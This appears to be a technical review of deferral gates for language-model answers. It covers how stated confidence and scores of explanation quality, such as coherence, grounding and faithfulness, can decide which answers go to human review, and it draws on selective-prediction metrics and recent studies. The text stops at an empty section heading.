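# Using mismatch between a model's confidence and its explanation to decide when a human should review

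## What a deferral gate decides and how it is judged

Organisations that use large language models to answer medical, legal or financial questions often get more answers than their staff can check. A deferral gate is a rule that accepts some of these answers automatically and sends the rest to a person. Most gates use stated confidence, the probability of being right that a model writes out when asked. Models can also explain their answers with a reasoning trace (the text a model produces while working towards an answer), a summary of that trace, or a justification written afterwards. High confidence paired with poor reasons looks like a natural cue for human review, but a gate that uses only confidence will miss it.

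For example, Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law leaves the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach to separate implementing regulations. Suppose a compliance officer asks which article of the Law sets the deadline, and a model names an article, states 95% confidence and cites the article's content as its reason. That article contains no 72-hour deadline, so the reason does not support the answer. A gate that defers every answer with a stated confidence below 80% would let this one through.

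In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) put questions like this to three freely available models. When the deadline existed only in the regulations, the models still cited an article of the Law in six of nine responses. Nine responses is a small sample, but the pattern held across the benchmark, where fabricated citations had a mean stated confidence of 0.91 and 91% of them had a stated confidence of at least 0.8.

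Newer models have the problem too. The pilot study in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna legal questions from which the correct holding (the rule a court decision stands for) was missing. The model picked a wrong holding in 60% of them, at an average stated confidence of 0.91. Yet discarding every answer below 0.90 cut the wrong picks to about the level that a specialised decision model achieved as a veto, though finding the right threshold required labelled data. Confidence alone can therefore work well, and a second signal has to outperform it at its best threshold.

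### Coverage and selective risk

Selective prediction is the general term for letting a predictor answer some cases and hold back on others. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for rejecting cases and described how errors fall as rejections rise. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the subject its modern form, which describes any gate by two quantities.

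Coverage is the share of answers that the gate accepts without review. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted answers. If a gate accepts A answers out of n, and W of the accepted ones are wrong, coverage is A/n and selective risk is W/A. (El-Yaniv and Wiener's version also allows for gates that accept a case with some probability, and for losses other than simple right and wrong.)

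In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, GPT-4o answered 237 questions from a Chinese nurse licensing examination and got 71 wrong, an error rate of 30.0%. It rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 on 232 of them, and 67 of those were wrong. A gate that accepted every answer rated 8 or more would have had a coverage of 97.9% and a selective risk of 67/232, or 28.9%. Reviewers would have received only five answers. Four of those were wrong, which is an excellent hit rate, but the gate would have given almost no protection because it let through the other 67 errors.

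Selective risk should be computed only over the answers that the model keeps. If deferred cases counted as correct because a person handles them, any gate could improve its score just by deferring more. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) measures accuracy only on the kept answers. Its gate deferred the questions with the longest reasoning traces, on the theory that models write more when they are unsure. On 500 hard mathematics problems, deferring 7.5% of the questions cut Qwen3 235B-A22B's error rate from about 3% to under 1%. The same rule did not help OpenAI's o3. The Qwen3 result rests on about 14 wrong answers, so it is better evidence that such a gate can work than of how well it will work elsewhere.

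Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and selective risk. To evaluate a score across all thresholds, an evaluator sorts the answers from highest score to lowest and computes the error rate for the first answer, then the first two, and so on down the list. Plotting these error rates against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. At the right-hand end of the curve, the gate accepts every answer, so the risk is the model's ordinary error rate. As coverage shrinks, the risk drops quickly if the score is good and stays flat if it is useless.

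Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this area as the average selective risk over all coverages. That average includes coverages nobody would use, such as accepting 5% of the answers. A team that can review one answer in ten cares about the risk at 90% coverage, so *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage as well as the area.

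Other studies divide the same errors by a different total. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of all answers that are both wrong and above a confidence threshold. For a confidence gate, this equals coverage times selective risk. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of all wrong answers that nobody reviews. At a fixed coverage, these two measures and selective risk all rank competing gates the same way on the same set of answers.

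Park and colleagues' benchmark also shows how a review budget can hide differences between scores. Half of its 720 answers were wrong, and reviewers could look at 144. Even a perfect ranking would have left 216 of the 360 errors (60%) unreviewed. An ordinary risk score left 60.5%. Almost every answer it sent for review was wrong, so adding a second signal could not have caught noticeably more errors.

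### Calibration is not discrimination

A model's stated confidence can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. It is well calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones, and only discrimination determines which cases a gate should defer.

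The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. An evaluator groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with a stated confidence of 90% and 40 with a stated confidence of 70%. It gets 48 of the 60 right (80%), a gap of ten points, and 28 of the 40 right (70%), a gap of zero. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or six points.

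The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score that always ranks right answers above wrong ones gets 1.0, and random scoring gets 0.5 on average.

A model that states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 900 right is perfectly calibrated. But every pair of answers is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. A gate with a threshold of 85% accepts all 1,000 answers, and one with a threshold of 95% defers them all. If reviewers have time for 100 cases, the gate can only choose them at random. On average, those cases will include ten errors, leaving 90 among the 900 accepted answers, so the selective risk is still 10%. A model that states 60% whenever it is right and 50% whenever it is wrong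 is very badly calibrated, but a threshold of 55% accepts all its right answers and defers all its wrong ones.

Real models come close to giving the same confidence on every answer. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found that GPT-4o mini rated its confidence at 9 out of 10 on 84% of its answers about radiology reports, and that no model's ratings had a correlation with accuracy above 0.124. A confidence threshold must send either all of the answers with the same rating to review or none of them. Further information that could rank those answers, such as the quality of the explanation, could therefore help a lot.

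Good calibration figures can hide all this. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence signals and found their calibration errors indistinguishable, at 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037. But agreement among repeated answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that accuracy varied far more between its high and low scores. The pooled comparison used somewhat different questions for each signal. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a model trained to choose between solving a problem and handing it over. The model chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8%, but 21% of its individual choices were wrong.

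*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) suggests that well-calibrated scores could trigger human review of medical answers, though a gate needs more than calibration. When scores are well calibrated, answers given 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time, but this does not guarantee that the wrong answers fall below an 80% threshold.

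Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, put the typical AUROC of confidence signals on factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of its correct answers. If all withheld answers went to human review, reviewers would receive about 62% of all cases, by simple arithmetic. At an AUROC of 0.85, reaching the same error rate still means withholding about 28% of correct answers, which would send about 43% of cases to review. This leaves enough room for improvement to make a second signal worth looking for.

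### Four properties of an explanation

"Explanation quality" covers at least four things. Coherence is whether the answer follows from the explanation as written. Grounding is whether the input or other evidence supports the explanation's factual claims. Validity is whether the explanation's steps are correct. Faithfulness is whether the explanation reports what produced the answer.

In a hypothetical case, a child's chart gives a weight of 20 kg and a protocol sets a dose of 15 mg per kilogram. A model recommends 250 mg. Its explanation cites both figures, states that 20 times 15 is 250, and concludes that the dose is 250 mg. The explanation is grounded, because both figures match the documents. It is coherent, because the recommendation follows from the last step. It is not valid, because 20 times 15 is 300. If the chart also records an earlier dose of 250 mg, and the model still recommends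 250 mg when a tester changes the weight to 30 kg, the explanation is probably unfaithful as well, because the model seems to have copied the old dose and added a calculation that it did not use to reach its answer.

If the model had instead misread the weight as 25 kg and correctly calculated 375 mg, its explanation would have been coherent and its arithmetic valid, but its premise would have been false. A checker who didn't open the chart would have passed it. The Saudi citation also rests on a false premise, and Alrajeh proposes a grounding check that looks up every cited article in the official text before anyone sees the answer.

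The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) surveys them and finds that "faithfulness" is used to mean both consistency with the source text and an accurate account of the model's internal process. A high "faithfulness" score in one paper may therefore measure what another would call grounding. The survey applies its own term, "coherence", to every step, so a trace that adds 42 to 16 without having said where the 42 came from is incoherent at that point.

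All four properties are distinct from correctness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trace can faithfully report what a model relied on and still be wrong. Explanations can even be less faithful when the answer is right. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models medical examination questions, deleted the clinical concepts each model had cited, one at a time, and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer, with a rate of 21.2% for right answers and 39.8% for wrong ones. One likely reason is that an easy question still contains enough clues after one is deleted. In this study, a gate that deferred the least faithful explanations would have sent reviewers the right answers first.

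### The comparison that matters

An explanation score improves a gate if adding it to stated confidence lowers selective risk at equal coverage.

A fair comparison between two gates holds coverage equal, so that both defer the same share of answers. Suppose a confidence gate defers 10% of answers, and a team adds a rule that also defers any answer with a poor explanation. The new gate defers 18%, and fewer errors get through. Some of that reduction would have come from any extra review, so the new gate should be compared with a confidence gate whose threshold has been raised until it also defers 18%. The same test applies to a gap rule, which defers when confidence far exceeds the explanation score, and to any other way of combining the two signals. It comes before any decision about how to weigh errors against reviews.

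When the review queue has a fixed size, each case added because of its explanation score displaces another. For example, a model might produce 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, when reviewers can handle only 200. If confidence alone puts 50 errors in the queue, the other 50 are among the 800 accepted answers, a selective risk of 6.25%. Using the explanation score might then replace 40 of the queued cases. If the added cases include 15 errors and the removed cases include 5, the queue now holds 60 errors and the risk falls to 5%. If the added cases include 5 errors and the removed cases include 15, the risk rises to 7.5%.

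Explanation scores can fail this test even when they measure explanations accurately, because models often reach right answers through bad reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics on which the rate of correct answers with invalid traces reached 51.8%. A perfect detector of invalid steps would send all of these correct answers to a reviewer, using up reviews that might have gone to wrong answers.

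## Getting a usable confidence number from the model

An explanation score has to outperform the confidence score a team already has, so the first step is to get the best confidence score possible. The simplest method is to ask the model in the prompt to state its confidence as a percentage after its answer. A team can also ask for confidence in a separate call, offer words instead of numbers, have the model reason first, or average over several attempts. Each choice can change which answers go to review, even when the answers stay the same.

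A model's stated confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones very well. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia set, then dropped one question whose correct answer is disputed. Confidence given alongside the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, well above the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues consider typical. But DeepSeek got only nine questions wrong and Sonnet eight. With nine errors, moving one from the lowest confidence to the highest would lower the AUROC by 0.11.

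Even those few errors were hard to count, because automatic matching against the reference answers had marked four of DeepSeek's right answers and three of Sonnet's as wrong. In one case, the reference answer listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model had correctly answered eight. A right answer given with high confidence but marked wrong looks like overconfidence, so a team measuring its own baseline should check the apparent errors by hand.

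### With the answer or in a second call

A team can make a second call that shows the model its finished answer and asks for the probability that the answer is correct. This costs more but doesn't require changing the prompt that produces the answers. In the TriviaQA audit, it made the ranking worse for DeepSeek (0.920) and better for Sonnet (0.959), but there were too few errors for either difference to mean much. The change in scale was clearer. DeepSeek's second-call confidence averaged 0.776, although 91% of its answers were right, so a threshold chosen for one method would not suit the other.

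Larger comparisons also give little reason to add a second pass. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three prompts that ask for confidence with the answer and three that have the model reread its whole reasoning trace in a second pass. The best prompts of each kind scored within 0.01 AUROC of each other in mathematics, science and the humanities. Telling the model to look for hedging words in the second pass gave the worst results in all three fields.

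The main argument for a separate call comes from Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). While a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers, and a property such as "likely to be right" can correspond to a direction in the space of possible lists. Miao and Ungar found one direction that tracked how often the model solved a question, with a correlation of 0.80, and another that tracked the confidence it stated. The two directions were almost perpendicular, so the internal state held information about likely errors that barely affected the stated confidence.

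Miao and Ungar then compared a prompt that asks only for a confidence rating with a joint prompt that asks for a rating and a solution. They used cosine similarity to measure how closely the directions for confidence and accuracy agreed, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. The similarity was 0.26 with the rating-only prompt and −0.63 with the joint prompt. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and recommend rating confidence in a separate pass.

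The experiment does not fully support that recommendation. The joint prompt asks for the rating first and the solution second, and Miao and Ungar took their measurements at the end of the prompt, before the model had written either. The measurements are therefore weak evidence about confidence that a model states after it has reasoned. Miao and Ungar also did not test whether the joint prompt's ratings are worse than the rating-only prompt's at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The rating-only prompt asks whether the model could solve the problem, without showing it an answer. A review gate needs a rating of a particular answer, but a rating of the question is the same whether the attempt is right or wrong.

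### Before or after reasoning

Developers train reasoning models to write long traces in which they try alternatives, check results and backtrack. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base, using six datasets. The prompt told each model to solve the question, assess its thinking and then pick one of ten confidence classes. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three measures: calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, with right as 1 and wrong as 0). Two of the six reasoning models have identical reported figures on every dataset, probably because of a copying error, so six of the 36 comparisons may be unreliable.

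The three exceptions were all on AUROC, the measure that matters most for a gate, and came from multiple-choice questions. On these, the ordinary models tended to state 95% if the answer they had worked out was among the options and 85% if it was not. Yoon and colleagues call this an unearned advantage. A gate could still use it, but only on multiple-choice questions.

To find out where the improvement came from, they cut each trace off after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its length and asked the model for an answer and a confidence rating at each point. On factual questions, accuracy hardly changed as more of the trace was included, but the reasoning models' confidence became steadily more accurate. Ordinary models' confidence showed no such trend, and for some it became less accurate.

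The researchers also edited the traces of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. When they removed the alternatives and backtracking, leaving only a straight path to the answer, accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at about 73%, but calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734. Removing the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence lowered AUROC less, to 0.763. Most of the benefit seems to come from working through the question, and less from reflecting on confidence. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning. Forcing longer traces did not reliably help.

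The gain for a gate is smaller than you might expect from "33 of 36". On TriviaQA, switching to a reasoning model raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.10, excluding the two models with identical figures.

Timing matters even more for agents, which may search the web for dozens of steps before answering. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models state their confidence at every step of such tasks. Confidence at the final step averaged an AUROC of 0.85 across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through, no signal they tested, including confidence, averaged above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all still averaged below 0.70.

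Confidence stated partway through an agent's run appears to be a poor predictor of the outcome because agents change course. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, 87% of runs contained at least one detectable switch to a new line of search, and the average was 8.5 switches. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent stated 70% confidence in a search that it soon abandoned, 55% in the one that led to the right man, and 95% at the end. Confidence stated before the last switch in a run had almost no correlation with the outcome, but within five steps after that switch the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5. A system that decides when a human should review an agent's work should therefore use the confidence stated with the finished answer.

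### Numbers, words and scales

Models asked for a number from 0 to 100 use very few of the numbers available. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that each model's three favourite values covered between 78% and 92% of its answers. Gemini stated exactly 100 on 68% of them, and only 79% of those were right. No threshold can be stricter than 100, so a gate using these numbers could not have got its selective risk below 21%. (Gemini's figures are hard to square with each other, though: its overall accuracy was 78%, and an AUROC of 0.79 seems too high if its most confident answers were barely better than average.)

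Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which beat 0 to 100 for every model they tried. They scored each scale by metacognitive efficiency, a ratio that is 1 when confidence captures all the available information about which answers are right. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. This may be because models mostly state multiples of five on a 0 to 100 scale anyway, and a 0 to 20 scale has a step for each. The gain is modest, but the change takes no extra work. Starting the scale at 60 to spread out the high ratings made the results worse, because the models' ratings crowded even closer to the top.

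Words such as "likely" or "almost certain" are easier for people to read than bare probabilities, and they can improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues tested both formats on two factual datasets. For all four reasoning models tested, bare probabilities had equal or worse calibration error than words but a higher AUROC. EXAONE-Deep, for example, had an AUROC of 0.805 on TriviaQA with words and 0.841 with probabilities. Bare probabilities are the better choice for a review gate because it depends on discrimination, which AUROC measures, although Yoon and colleagues consider them the poorer format because of their calibration.

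Very coarse confidence scales are the worst at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the same model to state confidence in different formats. On mathematics, its AUROC was 0.74 with three labels (low, medium and high), 0.79 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.82 with probabilities.

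The wording of the request also changes the confidence number. Meyer and colleagues kept each TriviaQA answer fixed and repeated the second call with two equivalent prompts. In one, they asked for the chance of being right on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other, they asked for the chance of being wrong and subtracted it from one. Compared with the original second call, these prompts moved four to nine of the 99 answers (4% to 9%) across a threshold of 0.8, in a test where each model made only eight or nine errors. A team that rewords the prompt therefore has to choose the threshold again.

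### One sample or several

A team can get two more scores by asking the model the same question several times. The first is the average stated confidence of the attempts that gave the most common answer. The second is the percentage of attempts that gave that answer, regardless of stated confidence. If four of five attempts answer B, with confidences of 90%, 90%, 80% and 80%, and the fifth answers C, the average confidence is 85% and the agreement is 80%.

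Averaging confidence over several attempts helps, most of all in mathematics. Del and colleagues found that going from one attempt to eight raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.81 in mathematics, from 0.74 to 0.78 in science and from 0.69 to 0.73 in the humanities. Outside mathematics, most of the gain came within the first five attempts. Agreement among attempts did worse than averaged confidence in all three groups, but combining the two did better than either alone. Law was an exception, with an AUROC of 0.67 for agreement among eight attempts and 0.59 for averaged confidence. Agreement also had better resolution in the earlier comparison of three confidence signals, so neither score is always better.

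Agreement between repeated attempts fails to reveal an error when the model makes the same mistake every time. In the TriviaQA audit, agreement with three extra attempts had an AUROC of only 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. All three extra attempts repeated the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. A gate that skipped human review when the answers were unanimous would have missed those six errors.

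For agents, each extra attempt means another full run. Li and colleagues compared final-step confidence from one run with ten scores based on eight runs. The single-run confidence did better on both web-search benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, one of the ten scores, which measured agreement, did better for both models tested. Since eight runs use about eight times as much compute, confidence from one run is the sensible starting point.

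### What separates good results from bad

The least encouraging evidence comes from small models. In a preregistered study, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) put 524 TriviaQA questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95 or higher, although the models got only about 59% to 76% of the questions right. Two models never stated a confidence below 50. AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Most of that separation came from the few answers with confidence below the ceiling.

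| Source | Models | Questions | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 | Trivia | 0.94–0.96 |
| Li and colleagues | Five open-weight models, 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters | Web research and expert questions, final step | 0.74–0.92 |
| Dai and Wang | Six models, including GPT-5.2 | Knowledge, mathematics, misconceptions | 0.74–0.88 |
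| Yoon and colleagues | Four reasoning models, 32 billion parameters | Trivia | 0.76–0.80 |
| Del and colleagues | Three reasoning models, 8 to 30 billion parameters | Engineering / health / law | 0.79 / 0.70 / 0.57 |
| Cacioli | Seven models, 3 to 9 billion parameters | Trivia | 0.53–0.68 |

Three of these studies used TriviaQA. On that dataset, the ranking improves from Cacioli's small models to the 32-billion-parameter models, and again to the two commercial ones. Prompts and scoring also differed, so size may not explain the whole gap. But Dai and Wang's prompt was almost as bare as Cacioli's, and their larger models still reached at least 0.74.

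A small model can do well in the right conditions. Del and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model that was trained on the reasoning traces of a much larger model and had room to write very long traces of its own. On a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.81 for a 20-billion-parameter model and 0.76 for a 30-billion-parameter model.

The subject of the questions can matter as much as the model. Del and colleagues used the same models and prompt for every subject, yet AUROC ranged from 0.79 in engineering to 0.57 in law, which is not far above chance. Similarly, Yoon and colleagues' reasoning models, excluding the two with identical figures, scored between 0.78 and 0.84 on one set of mathematics questions but between 0.54 and 0.59 on graduate-level questions from other subjects. A baseline measured on trivia or mathematics is therefore a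 poor guide to how a gate will perform on legal or medical answers. A second signal has the most room to help in law, where AUROC was lowest.

A badly built prompt can ruin the result by itself. Cacioli also tried ten word classes, and accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. But that prompt included an instruction to rate "the answer above" and no instruction to give an answer, so the drop is not good evidence against word classes.

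### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

A team that can train its own model can also reward accurate confidence directly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions and the training process strengthens whatever earns a high reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and training of this kind can make overconfidence worse. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

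reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses 0.01. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward reaches its maximum of p² when q equals p. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

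Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. Compared with training for correctness alone, this method reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, but lowered accuracy from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six datasets outside the training data, the model's AUROC was 0.68, while the correctness-only model's was 0.50. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward.

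Wang and colleagues found an obstacle to this kind of training. A model learns only from the confidence values it tries, and the three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses before training. In their analysis, the strength of the training signal for each value is proportional to the probability that the model states it. A value the model almost never states therefore gets almost no signal, even when it would earn a higher reward.

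They address this by first training the model on examples. For each question, they sample 50 responses and give each one a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question in 30 of 50 attempts, its correct responses get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. They then balance the examples so that low targets appear as often as high ones. For Qwen3-8B, the calibration reward alone raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.72 to 0.82, and adding the earlier round of training raised it to 0.86. Training used only mathematics questions, and the gains on other subjects were smaller. AUROC there rose from 0.66 to 0.69 with the reward alone and to 0.71 with both.

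## Scoring the explanation: coherence, grounding and validity

Stated confidence is already a number, but an explanation is text, so a gate must convert the explanation into a score. The four main methods for doing this catch different errors.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (coherence) | Question, explanation, answer | Probability that the answer follows from the explanation | One short model call, or several to average | False premises, and justifications that fit a wrong answer |
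| Claim support (grounding) | Explanation, source documents | Share of claims with support, or the score of the weakest claim | One check per claim | Bad inferences from true facts, omissions, errors in the source |
| Step checking (validity) | Question, reasoning steps | A verdict on each step, or the place of the first error | Usually one call per step | Many conceptual mistakes, and steps the model left out |
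| Resampling (stability) | Question, repeated access to the model | Probability of the answer across several explanations | Several full runs | Mistakes that the model makes every time |

### Factuality and consistency in early explanations

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) introduced the idea of using a prompted language model's explanations to spot its wrong answers. Ye and Durrett gave four GPT-3-era models a few worked examples with explanations, so that the models would explain their own answers in the same style. They then judged the explanations on grounding, which they call factuality, and coherence, which they call consistency.

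When asked how many chapters the manga artist Yōko Shōji's most famous work has, InstructGPT gave 64 in its explanation, a number that belonged to a different title in the supplied text. Its answer followed from the explanation, but the explanation was not factual. When asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, the model copied their birth years, 1835 and 1808, from the text and then answered Atzerodt. That explanation was factual but inconsistent with the answer.

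The clearest results come from a synthetic task with 250 test questions. Each question listed statements such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", then asked something like who hangs out with a student. A correct explanation consists of two sentences from the list, so simple rules can check it. When InstructGPT answered first and explained afterwards, 95.2% of its explanations were consistent but only 51.6% were factual. Factuality matched the correctness of the answer in 89.6% of cases (both held or neither did), while consistency matched it in only 57.2%.

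The difference is clearer when each check is used to decide which answers to defer to a human. The percentages imply that the model got 113 of the 250 questions wrong. Deferring the 121 answers with nonfactual explanations would have caught 104 of those errors, leaving 9 among the 129 accepted answers (7%). Deferring the 12 answers with inconsistent explanations would have caught 9 errors, leaving 104 among 238 (44%). A model that writes its explanation to fit an answer it has already given will rarely contradict itself, so a coherence check will flag few of its answers.

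The result was less clear when the explanation came first. InstructGPT's explanations were then consistent only 64.8% of the time on the synthetic task, and consistency matched correctness slightly more often than factuality did (68.8% against 66.5%). Consistency also beat factuality for OPT, by a wider margin. Factuality did better in the other comparisons Ye and Durrett reported.

Ordinary text has no fixed list of sentences to match, so they approximated factuality with word overlap. For each sentence E of an explanation, they found the source paragraph P that shared the most words with it, and calculated what share of the sentence's words appeared there. The explanation's score, v, was that of its worst sentence:

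v = min over E of (max over P of |E ∩ P| / |E|)

They then trained a calibrator that adjusts the model's probabilities using this score:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

p holds the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers, and p̂ holds the adjusted ones. The calibrator learns the weights W and offsets b from labelled cases, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that sum to 1. The probabilities in p are read from the model's output, not taken from a written statement of its confidence.

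On E-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the calibrator reached 68.5% accuracy with 128 labelled examples, compared with 65.4% for a calibrator that used the probabilities alone. The adjustment can raise accuracy by changing which answer has the highest probability, so this gain is little evidence that the calibrator would help decide which cases to defer to a human.

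The result on an adversarial version of HotpotQA, which adds misleading paragraphs, is closer to what a gate does. The area under the coverage-accuracy curve, the counterpart of the risk-coverage curve, rose from 64.4 to 68.8. The 64.4 comes from uncalibrated probabilities, but the comparison is reasonable because rescaling a single probability would not change the ranking. Scores varied by about three points between training sets, so the 4.4-point gain is suggestive but not firm.

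Newer models have long since replaced these four and would rarely fail the synthetic task. Still, the link between factuality and correctness was no weaker in the strongest of them, text-davinci-002. When it answered first, it got 81.6% of the synthetic questions right, and factuality matched correctness in 95.8% of cases.

### Do coherent explanations come with right answers?

Results from newer studies differ. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) tested seven models on four datasets and found a correlation of −0.083 between coherence and correctness (p = 0.676, 95% confidence interval −0.435 to 0.291). But each of the 28 data points was one model's average on one dataset, so the result doesn't show whether a model's coherent answers are right more often than its incoherent ones.

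Their measure of coherence was also narrow. A small language model checked each pair of neighbouring sentences for contradictions, and an explanation with only one sentence scored the maximum of 1.0. Phi-2, the least accurate model at 42.6%, had the highest coherence score. Across the seven models, average coherence was lower on school mathematics (about 0.73) than on yes/no commonsense questions (about 0.89), although average accuracy was higher on mathematics (65% compared with 54%).

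*What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) looked at individual solutions instead. Specialists in mathematics education labelled every step of 100 solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of the solutions contained at least one error. The specialists marked a step as relevant if it addressed a necessary part of the problem, and as coherent if it followed from the steps before it. Among the flawed solutions, those in which every step was both relevant and coherent reached the right final answer 52% of the time, compared with 24% for the rest. That comparison rests on about 50 solutions, and because it combines relevance and coherence, it can't show how much coherence contributed by itself.

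Both findings can be true, because a correlation across models can differ from the correlation across one model's answers. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions:

| | Right answers | Coherent explanations | Right when coherent | Right when incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 52 | 48 of 52 (92%) | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Model B | 50 | 70 | 45 of 70 (64%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |

Within each model, coherent answers are right much more often. Comparing the models' averages suggests the reverse, because Model B is more coherent and less accurate. In other cases, better models can write more coherent explanations even though coherence doesn't separate any one model's right answers from its wrong ones. A gate usually handles one model on one kind of task, so it should be based on how coherence relates to correctness within that model's answers.

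Two other studies of individual traces also point in different directions. *CORA* (2026) sorted a 7-billion-parameter vision model's answers to illustrated mathematics problems by whether they matched the model's reasoning. Only 2.4% of the mismatched answers were right, compared with 23% of the matched ones. A mismatch was therefore a strong sign of error, but a match was no reason to trust an answer, since 77% of matched answers were wrong. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compared correct and incorrect traces from people and models. For people, logical coherence took up a larger share of the correct traces than of the incorrect ones, but for models it took up a smaller share.

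A team can score coherence by asking a judge model whether the answer follows from the explanation. *FACT-E* (2026) uses a close variant, in which a model decides N separate times whether a chain of reasoning is enough to reach the correct answer. The score is the average probability of "yes", with each "no" verdict counting as zero. If four of five verdicts are "yes", each with a probability of 0.9, the score is 4 × 0.9 / 5, or 0.72. The judge doesn't have to verify each step.

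### Checking claims against a source

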